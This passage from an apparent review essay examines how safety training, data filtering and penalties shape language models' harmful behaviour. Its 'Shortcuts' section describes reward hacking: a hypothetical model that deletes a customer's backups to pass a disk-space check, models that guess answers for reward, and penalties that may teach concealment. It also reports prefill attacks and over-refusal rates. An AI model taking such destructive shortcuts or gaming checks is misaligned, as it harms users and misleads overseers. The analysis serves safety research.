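The effect on safety depends largely on which answers developers choose to reject. For its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA rejected both harmful answers to dangerous requests and refusals of safe ones. Training on preferences unrelated to safety can weaken it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes DPO on ordinary users' choices between chatbots' answers. Afterwards, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points, presumably because users tend to prefer an answer to a refusal. In models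 whose pretraining had ended with text about safety, it fell by 6.8 points.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) makes a stronger case for penalties. It argues that imitation alone is not enough to make reasoning models safe, because the results vary with the training examples and the models often get worse at reasoning. It finds reinforcement learning more dependable. That may well be right, but reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from its own answers, so the advantage may not come from the penalties.

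*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that prohibitions are easier to learn than preferences, because errors can be listed whereas good answers vary endlessly with context. It cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that training a model only to unlearn bad outputs made it as safe as standard training on human preferences did, with 2 per cent of the computation. This is some evidence that penalties alone can reduce harm. The general argument is less convincing, because wrong answers to the logic puzzles were no easier to list than right ones, and people keep inventing new ways to cause harm.

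Another problem with all the DPO comparisons is that DPO gives a model extra training and new chosen answers along with the rejected ones. To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers would need to give a second model the same amount of training on the same chosen answers, without the rejected ones.

### Whether models need to read about harm

A language model may learn about harm from pretraining text, much as a child with CIP learns about it from parents' warnings. Researchers can test how much this knowledge matters by training a model without that text.

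Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained small models on clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then trained the models either on good examples or with direct preference optimization (DPO), and scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, models pretrained without 4chan text scored 28.0 after training on good examples and 29.7 after DPO. With 10 per cent 4chan text, the scores were 25.8 and 13.0.

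Rejected answers therefore gave a clear advantage only when the model had been trained on toxic text. This is probably because the toxic text gave the model a sharper internal representation of toxicity, and the researchers found signs of this inside the network. A penalty can suppress a kind of behaviour more precisely if the model can already distinguish it from others. The experiment used models with only about a billion parameters and tested abusive language, which is a milder harm than a working recipe for a poison. The training data was also general-purpose, so DPO may work differently when the rejected answers are chosen for being toxic.

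Removing harmful text from a model's training data does not always remove the harmful knowledge. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with texts stating which drugs caused which outcomes in an invented medical world. They counted a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but counted naming a drug in answer to a request to cause heart failure as harmful. After they removed every harmful text, the model could still use the side effects to work out which drug would cause a given harm. It refused direct requests, but when the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it gave the harmful information 31 per cent of the time. This rose to 43 per cent after further training on harmless material.

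Removing the side effects as well brought both figures close to zero, but the model's accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. Keeping the side effects and adding a short label after each passage, marking it as safe or unsafe, worked better. A model trained this way gave harmful answers 7.6 and 2.2 per cent of the time in the same two tests and scored 75 per cent on safe questions. It learned to classify its own text as safe or unsafe while generating it, without any penalty.

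Filtering training data works better against some harms than others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological weapons kept models from acquiring that knowledge, and that later tampering did not easily restore it. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against models using toxic language or being willing to help with harmful requests. The paper suggests that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, and may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

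Two other results favour filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing unwanted tokens from pretraining text made it easier to teach models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. Filtering only near the end of pretraining worked far worse. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages before training made a model much less toxic but slightly reduced the quality of its writing.

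Rewriting can also add explanations like those a parent gives a child. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a mother explains to her child why the picture is so terrible. They filtered out the most harmful text, rewrote much of the rest, and added refusals and moral lessons. Attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded against their model 8.4 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for an ordinary model, but their model refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Because the researchers combined these changes, the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

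Warnings in text can even backfire. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that a model trained on text in which insecure code follows the label "do not use" learns to write that code after the label. A model trained to predict text learns what usually follows a warning, which may be the thing it warns against. A child whose father shouts "don't touch that" also sees his face and feels his hand pull her back, so she can learn from more than the words.

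Text therefore gives a model much of what instruction gives a child with CIP, and in far greater quantity. But text alone provides no equivalent of a parent who watches what the child does next, and it includes instructions for causing harm as well as reasons to avoid it.

### Shortcuts that earn the full reward

A model that can identify an action as harmful may still take it if training rewards the result. Suppose a model must free disk space and is graded only on whether the space is free. In 15 of 16 attempts, it looks for unneeded files and doesn't find enough. In the other, it deletes a customer's backups and passes. GRPO scores the deletion at nearly +4 and each of the failed attempts at about −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to delete backups.

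In this example, the model may have deleted the backups only once because of what it had read about them. But GRPO gives a rare success a larger boost than a common one, so the shortcut is reinforced more strongly because it is rare. If the honest method also works and all 16 attempts pass, every attempt's reward equals the average and the shortcut stays as rare as it was. Reward is therefore most likely to override a model's knowledge of harm when the model cannot complete the task honestly.

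Learning only from successes would not help, since the deletion counts as a success. Learning only from failures would not reward the deletion directly, but penalising the honest attempts would still shift some probability towards it. Xu and colleagues' method would weaken this effect by multiplying the penalties by 1/16, the share of attempts that passed.

Their programming experiments are the closest real test, although the shortcuts there were wrong programs rather than harmful acts. After GRPO training on one benchmark, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than the untrained model on two of three others, while the negative-only method improved all three. This fits the idea that GRPO had taught the model tricks for passing particular tests, but its answers had also become less varied, which would lower its scores too. After GRPO, the model still wrote many more correct programs on its first attempt,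 so rewarding some wrong answers did not stop it from learning. Tang and colleagues' experiments give a clearer case of a learned shortcut. The general model began to guess its answers, since a lucky guess received the same reward as careful work.

A model can fail to act on what it knows even when nothing rewards it for doing harm. After training on good examples, Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.4 per cent of harmful requests in tests by Zbib and colleagues, which were mostly in standard Arabic. It refused only 43.3 per cent in a separate set written in Arabizi, which spells Arabic in Latin letters. The model may have understood Arabizi less well, but its caution also seems to have depended on the written form used in its training.

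A penalty for deleting backups would reverse the outcome in the disk example. If the deletion scored −1 and the failed attempts still scored 0, GRPO would normalize the deletion's score to nearly −4. This works only if the checker detects that the backups are gone. Penalties can also teach a model to conceal what it does.
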